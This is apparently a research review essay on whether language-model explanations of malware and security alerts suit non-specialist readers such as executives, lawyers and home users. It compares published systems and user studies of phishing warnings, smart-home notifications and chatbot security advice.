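*Engaging with Boards to improve the management of cyber security risk*, a 2024 guide from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), says that company boards' most frequent complaint is perhaps that experts use jargon. The guide recommends leading with what matters to the business, such as downtime or the effect on clients, and leaving out product names. It gives "The firewall controls network traffic entering and leaving our organisation" as an example of a sentence that is neither too simple nor patronising. Security may get only 15 minutes of a board meeting,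 so explanations need to be brief, but the guide warns against leaving out important information.

Executives and lawyers often have to act before the analysis is finished. NCSC's *Responding to a cyber incident* reminds chief executives that UK organisations have 72 hours to report a notifiable breach of personal data to the regulator. Yet NCSC's *Guidance on effective communications in a cyber incident* tells them to avoid statements they may later have to retract, such as an announcement that there is no known impact on personal data.

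A summary of a sandbox report could easily lead to that mistake. Suppose the program from the employee's laptop sent nothing during its run. "The program sent no files during the three minutes it ran on a test machine" is accurate and clear. "The program does not steal data" is shorter and sounds more useful, but the company might have to retract it a week later.

The communications guide also advises giving each audience the detail it needs while keeping the core points the same for everyone. A system like Ali's, which produces a text for each kind of reader, therefore has to make sure the texts agree on the facts.

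The guides are sensible, but security officials wrote them about incidents in general. They don't show which details of a malware analysis a lawyer would use. The interviews don't show this either, because even the six managers Thurner and colleagues interviewed were in charge of security. None of this evidence includes home users.

### The claim that earlier tools wrote for experts

Saha and colleagues built MaLAware because they thought earlier language-model systems served experts and confused everyone else. They call the output of Richards's tool technical, and write that Yan and colleagues' system caters to experts and does not describe behaviour in readable text. They also cite Pordanesh and Tan on GPT-4's limits in detailed reverse engineering.

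Richards built the tool for analysts, though, and Yan and colleagues designed theirs for a classifier rather than a person. MaLAware was designed with executives in mind, but its summaries scored as difficult or very difficult to read, so they suit those readers poorly.

### Five possible causes

Several features of the published systems could explain this. Researchers have seldom varied one feature at a time, and none of them measured the effect on non-specialists, so most of the evidence comes from comparing systems that differ in many ways.

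Some teams mainly wanted to detect malware. That goal fully explains why Yan and colleagues' text misses what readers need, but it does not explain the same problem in the Hitachi trial or Richards's tool, which were both meant to help people understand code. Ali also built a malware detector and still got simple text for end users. Even researchers whose goal is explanation tend to imagine a specialist reader. In their review, Hu and colleagues define the category of interpretability work as making code comprehensible "to human analysts".

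Narrow input is a stronger explanation, though only a partial one. A model given one function or call may miss the purpose of the whole program. Missing context can explain why an account leaves out consequences, since no sandbox report includes who owns the infected laptop or which customer files were on it. Neither explains the difficult vocabulary, and MaLAware's prose is hard to read even though its model receives a report on the entire run.

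The wording of the prompt may explain some of that. In three of their five requests, Fujii and Yamagishi told GPT-4 to act as a malware analyst or to write as in a malware analysis article. The analyst role seems to have had little effect on length, making explanations only about 1% longer than the plain request did, whereas asking for a summary made them 30% shorter. The researchers did not measure how hard the texts were to read, and none of their requests mentioned a non-specialist reader.

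Ali's prompts did name the reader, and the same models described the same files for each reader, so this is the closest thing to a controlled test of any of the five causes. The texts for end users were easier to read than those for analysts, but the texts for managers were harder. Naming a reader therefore does not guarantee suitable text, and the ban on technical words in the end-user prompt may have mattered more.

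MaLAware's models did not train on its difficult reference descriptions, so the descriptions could affect which model scored best but not how any of the models wrote. MalGPT, MalSight and the model in *AutoMalDesc* did train on descriptions by specialists or other language models, which could therefore affect their style. In one *AutoMalDesc* example, the original model focuses on surface details of a malicious JavaScript program and misses its purpose. The trained model correctly writes that the program "employs the drive-by download attack technique". An analyst would find this more useful, but an employee might not know that a drive-by download means a web page can infect a computer without the visitor choosing to install anything.

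Judges, too, can influence a text only if somebody acts on their judgement. Richards's tool takes corrections from analysts, which would presumably make its summaries suit them better over time. In the Hitachi trial, the analysts gave their opinions after GPT-4 had written everything, so their preferences cannot explain the text they read. But relying on specialist judges does make it harder to notice that other readers are struggling.

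Specialists' opinions may not even represent those of other people in security. *A Study on the Effectiveness of Interpretable Machine Learning Explanations in Cybersecurity* (2024), a doctoral dissertation at Northcentral University, surveyed practitioners with nine questions about an explanation written by ChatGPT. Their views of it correlated with their experience and knowledge of security. The evidence is weak because the survey got fewer responses than planned and used only one explanation. All the respondents were practitioners, so the results don't show what a manager would have thought.

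On this evidence, the most convincing explanation for why the output misses what readers need is a lack of information about the whole program and the people affected, because better wording cannot make up for it. The difficult language probably comes more from prompts that do not describe the reader and, in trained systems, from examples written in technical language.

### How the main systems compare

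| System | Intended reader | Input | Source of the reference text | How the researchers judged the text | Tested on non-specialists? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yan and colleagues | A classifier | Name of one API call | None | Detection accuracy | No |
| Fujii and Yamagishi | Malware analysts | One function | A security vendor's article | Six malware analysts, a list of behaviours, word overlap | No |
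| MalSight | Reverse engineers | One function, with notes on the functions it calls | A language model and human experts | Similarity score, ten raters | No, though two raters were beginners |
| MalParse | Analysts | A whole Android app, one function at a time | None | Accuracy of verdicts, a worked example | No |
| *AutoMalDesc* | Threat researchers | One script | A language model with sandbox reports | Human readers, LLM judges | Not reported |
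| MalGPT | People without a security background | Features of one program file | ChatGPT, from VirusTotal reports | Similarity scores | No |
| MaLAware | Analysts, executives, legal advisers | A shortened sandbox report | The researchers | Similarity scores, reading ease | No |
| Ng and Milani Fard | Technical and non-technical readers | A VirusTotal report, with or without background documents | GPT-5.1 | BERTScore | No |
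| Ali | Analysts, managers, end users | A verdict and the features behind it | None | Reading level, count of features, Ali's own assessment | No |

None of the four systems in the last rows had both a full record of the malware's behaviour and a text whose difficulty researchers had measured for a specific kind of reader. Ng and Milani Fard's system and MaLAware came closest to having the full record, and Ali's had a text with measured difficulty.

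### The case for technical explanations

Technical text is appropriate when its readers are specialists. The analysts in Yong Wong and colleagues' study needed hashes, addresses and registry changes, and a plain account without these would make their work harder. When eSentire's analysts asked GPT-4 about a command, it often explained each part, along with the command's likely purpose and risks. The analysts had asked for this explanation, though a lawyer would find it tedious.

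Simplifying an account can also remove evidence. Ali's text for managers, for example, contained no feature names but included an unsupported warning about data. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) cites a study of incident summaries with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents. Summaries that a model wrote alone often left out critical details or contained errors. When analysts worked with the model, they could spend less effort and produce more readable and consistent summaries. This is a good reason to have an analyst edit the text, but the study did not compare plain and technical versions of the same account.

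Shorter text can keep the main points. For the one program in the Hitachi trial, the summaries covered as many behaviours as the longer explanations from the plain request, but counting behaviours could not show whether GPT-4 had dropped any expressions of doubt. A summary can express doubt without technical language. For example, "We do not know whether the program copied any passwords" tells the lawyer what remains to be found out.

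This may not matter much if people can ask a current model to rewrite a technical report for another reader. They already do something similar. At eSentire, some analysts gave GPT-4 a draft and asked it to "Make this better", then to shorten it. Several people Thurner and colleagues interviewed used models to draft reports, and staff also used them to explain technical terms in summaries for executives, although most considered this a modest benefit. One security operations centre tested model-written report text and then began using it in regular work.

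Current models are far more capable than the two small ones in Ali's thesis and can very probably rewrite an accurate technical report in everyday language. These examples come from usage records and interviews, so they show that people find such rewriting useful enough to do, but not that executives understand the result.

A rewrite also cannot answer questions that the original analysis left open. A model can turn "persistence via Run key" into "the program starts every time you log in", but if nobody has checked whether passwords left the laptop, an honest explanation has to include that gap. An analyst who knows the company can notice such gaps and investigate them before the report reaches the lawyer. Some of Thurner and colleagues' participants thought that only experts could reliably catch a model's mistakes, though others expected junior staff to benefit most from using one. A home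 user who pastes a sandbox report into a chatbot has no analyst to check it and may not know what to ask next.

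## Experiments with people outside security

No published experiment seems to have tested whether managers, lawyers or home users understand a language model's explanation of malware, or make better decisions because of it. The closest studies used technical readers, had people judge malware without a language model, or had a model write about something else, usually phishing or home networks. They also measured different things, from how much people liked a text to what they did after reading it.

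### Explanations of malware for technical readers

*TraceRAG* showed its reports on Android malware to specialists in Google's Android security team. They rated the verdict on the app accurate in 53% of their 30 responses and inaccurate in 17%, and were unsure in the other 30%. Some complained of too much detail and of irrelevant material about standard software components. The unsure responses may have come from specialists who wanted to examine the app themselves, which a home user could not do.

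In *Enhancing Android Malware Detection* (2024), experienced developers compared ChatGPT's reports with the output of existing malware detectors. They strongly preferred the ChatGPT reports for readability, comfort and friendliness. These ratings measure satisfaction, and the developers already knew what an app permission is.

Microsoft's randomised trials of Security Copilot, its AI assistant for security teams, come closer. The participants included security novices, and one task was to analyse a script. Microsoft reported that both novices and professionals worked faster and more accurately with Copilot. As in its phishing trial, Microsoft was testing a product it sells. The novices were also doing a junior analyst's work in Microsoft's security software, so their gains don't show that a lawyer could read the same explanation and decide whether to notify customers.

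### Judging real programs on a laptop

Ordinary people can be fairly good at recognising malware, at least when they are asked to look for it. Lit, Crowder and colleagues (2025), in *I'm regretting that I hit run*, gave 36 people a Windows laptop and asked them to judge six programs that appeared to come from colleagues through a workplace chat. Three were harmless: a printer driver, a file-sharing program and a disk tool. The others were ransomware, a cryptominer (which secretly uses the computer to generate cryptocurrency) and a program that gives an attacker remote control of the computer.

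Twelve participants, including a nurse, an actor and a social worker, had no technical background. Another 12 had a background in computing, and 12 had experience or an advanced degree in security. In a second session, they all judged six more programs, this time with a simplified version of Windows Task Manager that showed each program's processor and disk use, the files it opened, its publisher and the countries it connected to. Neither session used a language model.

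| Group | Correct without the extra information, of 72 | Correct with it, of 72 |
|---|---|---|
| No technical background | 49 (68%) | 57 (79%) |
| Computing background | 54 (75%) | 57 (79%) |
| Security background | 59 (82%) | 59 (82%) |

The paper gives 61 for the security group's first session, but only 59 fits the overall total. Across all groups, the share of malware that people recognised rose from 88% to 94%, and the share of harmless programs they recognised as harmless rose from 62% to 66%. People had not simply become more suspicious, since that would have lowered the second figure.

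The new tool may not have caused the improvement, though. Everyone used it in the second session, after an hour's practice on close variants of the same three pieces of malware. Lit and colleagues chose this order because seeing the tool first would probably have changed how people behaved without it. That reason is sensible, but the order makes it impossible to separate the tool's effect from that of practice. The researchers never told participants whether their answers were right, which would have limited how much they learned.

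Half of the gain among people without a technical background came from the cryptominer, which five of the 12 recognised in the first session and nine in the second. It had a polished installer with a licence agreement, and several participants took these as signs of a legitimate program.

Participants' comments suggest where an explanation might help. One person without a technical background asked what "21 CPU %" meant. Three participants thought the shield on some Windows icons marked a program as secure, when it means that the program will ask for administrator rights. Another saw the cryptominer, disguised as an Adobe updater, opening files and decided this was normal because Adobe offers online storage. The extra information was accurate, but it didn't include what a real Adobe updater normally does.

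Some participants were suspicious of a connection to Hong Kong. They were right, because the researchers had put the attacker's server there, but plenty of harmless software connects to servers abroad.

The experiment measured decisions about actual malware, so in that respect its results apply to real situations better than those of any other study here. But participants could run the programs before deciding. In the first session, they noticed the ransomware's changes to their files only after it had run. Their verdict was correct, but on a real computer the files would already have been encrypted. The 88% therefore doesn't estimate how many computers these people would have kept safe. Participants also only had to choose between "malicious" and "harmless", while the owner of an infected laptop has to work out what to do next.

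Lit and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which Aonzo and colleagues had 72 novices and 38 experts play a game, classifying programs from sandbox reports alone. Both groups relied on roughly the same features, such as network and file activity, so novices may have some idea of where to look. A natural next experiment would give half of the novices a language model's summary as well.

### Phishing warnings written by a model

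Phishing researchers have come closer to testing how a model's explanations affect what people do. In *Can Large Language Models Automate Phishing Warning Explanations?*, Cau, Desolda and colleagues (2025) compared explanations by two models with explanations by experts, using data from 750 people. Participants believed they were trying out a new email program. Their inbox held 14 emails, including two phishing messages and one genuine message that the system flagged by mistake. Anyone who clicked a link in one of these three saw a warning with a short explanation and could go back or continue to the website. The click-through rate is the share of warnings after which people continued.

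The models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B, each wrote explanations in two styles. A feature-based explanation names something suspicious about the email, the danger it poses and the possible consequences. A counterfactual explanation describes what would have made the email safe, such as a link that led to Instagram's real address. The experts' explanations were all feature-based. Each of the five groups had 150 people.

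| Explanation | All warnings | Phishing emails | Genuine email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, feature-based | 9.9% | about 10% | 9.8% |
| Claude, feature-based | 9.4% | 7.5% | about 13–14% |
| Llama, feature-based | 14.6% | 14.6% | 14.4% |
| Both models, feature-based | 12.0% | 11.0% | 14.1% |
| Both models, counterfactual | 11.4% | 12.0% | 10.0% |

The approximate figures follow from the others in the table. Another passage in the paper gives slightly different phishing rates of 8.9% for Claude and 14.3% for Llama.

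Claude's feature-based warnings had the lowest click-through rate on phishing emails, but no difference between any two groups was statistically significant. The gap between Claude and Llama was closest to significance (p = 0.084). The two styles of warning also did not differ significantly on the phishing emails or the genuine one.

Cau and colleagues conclude that Claude can replace human experts without weakening protection. The data are compatible with that but do not establish it. Even if everyone had seen all three warnings, the overall rate with Claude could plausibly have been anywhere from about four percentage points lower than with the experts' text to three points higher. The experts' results also came from an earlier study, so the researchers did not randomly assign people to read the experts' text or a model's.

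That earlier study, which used the experts' text, provides the best evidence that explanations help at all. People continued after 11.8% of warnings with an explanation and 20.8% of warnings without one.

The researchers also specified which suspicious feature the models should explain, checked the text for invented statements, and rejected several other models. One rejected explanation contained the false claim that ".com" addresses typically belong to "other types of companies" than Amazon. The experiment therefore shows how people respond to explanations that an expert has checked and approved, whereas a home user who consults a chatbot alone gets unchecked ones.

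### Obeying a false alarm

The mistaken warning on the genuine email may be the part of the experiment most relevant to malware. The models wrote explanations supporting it. Claude's feature-based text warned that the link might not lead to Facebook and that people could lose their password. People turned back after about 86% of the feature-based warnings and 90% of the counterfactual ones, much as they did for real phishing. On these figures, the explanations persuaded people to be careful but did little to help them tell a correct warning from a wrong one.

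Cau and colleagues recommend counterfactual explanations where false alarms are common, because fewer people continued to the genuine site after reading them (10.0%, compared with 14.1%). This contradicts their earlier statement that a higher rate is better for the genuine email, since continuing means the person has recognised the system's mistake. By that standard, the counterfactual warnings did worse, although the difference could be due to chance.

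Ignoring a genuine email does little harm, but a false explanation that a laptop contains ransomware could lead a family to erase it or a company to shut down a department. A malware detector with as many false alarms as MalParse could produce many such warnings.

### What made people stop

People rated Llama's warnings as easier to understand than the experts', but they clicked through them more often. Cau and colleagues call this a "Readability-Security Paradox" and suggest that simple, neutral wording may make a threat seem less serious. In a warning about a fake Instagram link, Claude wrote that "attackers will gain control of your Instagram account". Llama's version ended with "You might be giving away your private information."

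The specific consequence could well be more persuasive, but the difference in clicks was not statistically significant, so there may be no paradox to explain. In some groups, people who felt they understood the warning better were less likely to continue, which suggests that understanding a warning does not make people ignore it.

The researchers also asked people what they thought the warning meant, which tests comprehension more directly than a rating does. The two styles drew attention to different dangers. After reading feature-based explanations from the models, 61 people mentioned a risk to their personal information, compared with 29 after counterfactual ones. More people mentioned the link itself after counterfactual explanations (58, compared with 29). Few people misunderstood the warning completely, though one thought it meant the website had a bug.

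Both answers would be useful after a malware infection. The employee needs to know both that the program may have taken passwords and how it got onto the laptop. A phishing warning can cover either point in 50 words because the researchers have already identified the suspicious feature and the right response is always to go back, but a malware explanation often has to cover several behaviours and more than one response.

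Naming a consequence is also riskier when the evidence is incomplete. If people act on warnings that name a specific consequence, they will also act when that consequence is invented, as in the warning about data integrity in Ali's thesis.

### Alerts for home networks

Software that watches a home network for attacks produces alerts that are hard to read, such as "INDICATOR-SCAN ipEye SYN scan". Jüttner, Löffler and Buchmann (2025), in *Actionable Cybersecurity Notifications for Smart Homes*, had GPT-4o turn ten of these alerts into messages for owners of devices like smart speakers and cameras. It wrote 60 messages at three levels of difficulty and two lengths. The shorter messages had about 100 words and two instructions, and the longer ones had about 160 words and four instructions. Each of 130 people read 30 messages and rated each one from 1 to 7.

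| Level | How much people liked it | How understandable it was | How likely they were to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 2.96 | 4.14 | 3.62 |
| Intermediate | 3.77 | 4.52 | 4.34 |
| Expert | 3.23 | 3.60 | 3.81 |

People preferred the intermediate messages on all three measures, whatever their technical skill. They even rated these messages as more understandable than the beginner ones, which contained less jargon.

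The levels differed in their advice as well as their vocabulary, so this result doesn't show that harder language is easier to understand. An intermediate message might tell people to install updates and change the Wi-Fi password, while some beginner messages had awkward or generic advice, such as consulting a cybersecurity expert. People may have preferred the intermediate messages because they gave them something useful to do. An experiment on vocabulary would have to keep the advice the same.

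The effect of length depended on the level. People liked the longer beginner messages more than the short ones (3.24 versus 2.68) and felt more likely to act on them (3.82 versus 3.41), but found them no easier to understand. At the expert level, people found the shorter messages easier to understand (3.82 versus 3.37). A manager might prefer a longer account in everyday language to a short one full of technical terms, though the ratings aren't a direct test of that.

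Few participants were beginners. None rated their technical skill as very low, 11% rated it below the middle of the scale, and 68% rated it above. The study measured satisfaction, self-rated understanding and intentions, but participants did not have to follow the instructions or answer questions about the threat. The study also measured trust, but the paper omits those results because they were not significant.

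The printed intermediate message about an Amazon speaker would be hard to use in a comprehension test because it barely explains the threat. It mentions a possible security problem and then gives instructions. Someone could rate it 7 out of 7 for understandability without knowing whether an attacker had got into the network. So little explanation may be enough for a simple home device, but the owner of a laptop infected with password-stealing malware needs to know what happened before deciding which accounts to secure.

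### Text compared with charts

Researchers had long suspected that non-experts would find a language model's text easier to understand than SHAP charts. In *Can LLMs Explain AI?*, Freitas, Rodrigues and colleagues asked 38 people with varied backgrounds to compare the two as explanations of a classifier that detects attacks in network traffic. Fifteen participants had basic knowledge of security, 17 had intermediate knowledge, and six were advanced or specialists.

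Each person saw charts from SHAP and LIME, then explanations by GPT-5 and by GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller model that an organisation can run itself. Both models had received the SHAP and LIME results. Twenty-five people found GPT-5's explanation easy to understand, compared with 20 for GPT-OSS-20B's and 14 for the charts. When they had to choose one approach, 22 chose GPT-5, 13 GPT-OSS-20B and three the charts.

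This supports the suspicion, as far as preferences go. Freitas and colleagues write that the models' explanations were easier and more useful "especially for non-technical users", but they don't break the results down by participants' knowledge. Fewer than half of the 38 participants thought either model's text was suitable for non-technical people (15 for GPT-5's and 16 for GPT-OSS-20B's), and only eight thought the charts were.

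In a separate test, the models had to identify without help which features mattered most to the classifier. GPT-5's top three matched the SHAP and LIME results about two-thirds of the time, and GPT-OSS-20B's did about one-third of the time. Freitas and colleagues therefore left these unaided explanations out of the comparison with people. This was a sensible precaution, but it left untested whether the participants would have noticed the errors.

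### Grading a notification without its reader

*Does Johnny Get the Message?* (Jüttner and Buchmann, 2025) proposes a way to grade security notifications for everyday users. The method scores each notification from 0 to 4 on seven qualities: consequences, context, countermeasures, correctness, intuitiveness, personalisation and urgency.

The intuitiveness scale reflects what a home user has to do. A notification gets a 2 if the reader could follow the instructions without understanding the attack, a 3 if the reader could also assess the threat, and a 4 if everything is concise and free of specialist terms. The correctness scale depends partly on whether a reader could notice the mistake. An obvious error, such as a reference to a device the household doesn't own, gets a 2. An error that would take some research to find gets a 1, and one that leaves serious risks in place gets a 0. BERTScore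 doesn't distinguish between errors in this way, and the correctness scale would suit explanations of malware well.

Urgency is harder to grade. A notification earns full marks if it conveys and explains the urgency and its instructions reflect it. In the printed example, the original alert is about abnormal web traffic. GPT-4o's message states that this does not confirm an attack, but also calls it a serious concern that needs immediate attention and lists seven things to do. Jüttner and Buchmann gave the message a 4 for both urgency and correctness.

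That seems generous, because a household that received such messages for every odd piece of web traffic would soon stop reading them. In the phishing experiment, people who found the warning familiar were more likely to click through it, which Cau and colleagues attribute to habit. A malware version of this scheme would need to give marks for urgency only where the evidence justifies it.

In March 2025 the researchers graded four models by hand. Grok 3 did best, and repeated runs of GPT-4o varied considerably. DeepSeek R1 recommended the password "C@meraSunset2024" for a security camera. This looks strong to someone who has learned that passwords need capitals, digits and symbols, but an attacker could guess it quickly. All these models are now old, so the ranking matters less than this kind of mistake.

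The grades are the researchers' own opinions of the text, so they don't measure what users understand or do. Jüttner and Buchmann plan to compare their grades with users' assessments. Comparing them with what users understood would be even more useful.

### Asking a chatbot for advice

Many home users will skip the notification and ask a chatbot what to do. Prakash, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Learned, Lagged, LLM-splained*, graded 1,244 answers to the kinds of security questions that ordinary people ask. These were all 900 of GPT-4's answers, plus Llama 3's and Gemini's answers to 172 questions that GPT-4 had answered badly.

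GPT-4's answers were fully accurate 73% of the time and thorough 68% of the time. Of the 900 answers, 415 (46%) met all four of the researchers' standards, which were accuracy, thoroughness, relevance and directness. On 163 questions about antivirus software and malware, accuracy fell to 61%. The most common fault was wrong or incomplete directions for finding a setting, often because a product's menus had changed. All three models also advised people to make a backup before removing malware, which the graders marked as a mistake because the backup might include infected files.

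These error rates are out of date because today's models are far more capable, and those that can search the web can look up a product's current menus. Also, no lay person tried to follow the answers in the study, and security researchers judged only whether they were correct. But the study shows that an accurate explanation of malware can still lead to trouble if the advice that follows it is wrong.

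In *Can a Cybersecurity Question Answering Assistant Help Change User Behavior?*, Duesterwald, Yang and Sadeh asked people whether they had followed a model's advice. For ten days, 51 people asked GPT-4 their own security questions through a browser add-on. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of two versions. One passed on the question unchanged, while the other added that the person was not a technical expert and asked GPT-4 to explain the risks of ignoring its advice.

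| What people reported about the answers | Question alone | With the request to explain risks |
|---|---|---|
| Had followed the advice | 40% | 51% |
| Had followed it or planned to | 67% | 81% |
| Found the answer very helpful | 65% | 72% |

The difference in follow-through was statistically significant, and participants asked their own questions. However, they had to ask at least two a day and received reminders if they didn't, so they may have made up some questions to meet the quota. They also reported their own behaviour and may have exaggerated how much advice they took. Each person rated about 20 answers, so a few conscientious participants could account for part of the difference. The study had no group without an assistant, so it cannot show whether GPT-4 was better than an ordinary web search.

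The result fits the idea that people act when they know what is at stake. Duesterwald and colleagues checked the answers and judged them accurate, so following the advice in this study was usually good. Most of the questions probably had known answers that GPT-4 could draw on. A question about an unfamiliar file has no known answer until somebody analyses the file, and a model asked to stress the risks may instead describe what malware usually does. An experiment on malware would therefore have to include some wrong explanations and also count how many people acted on those.
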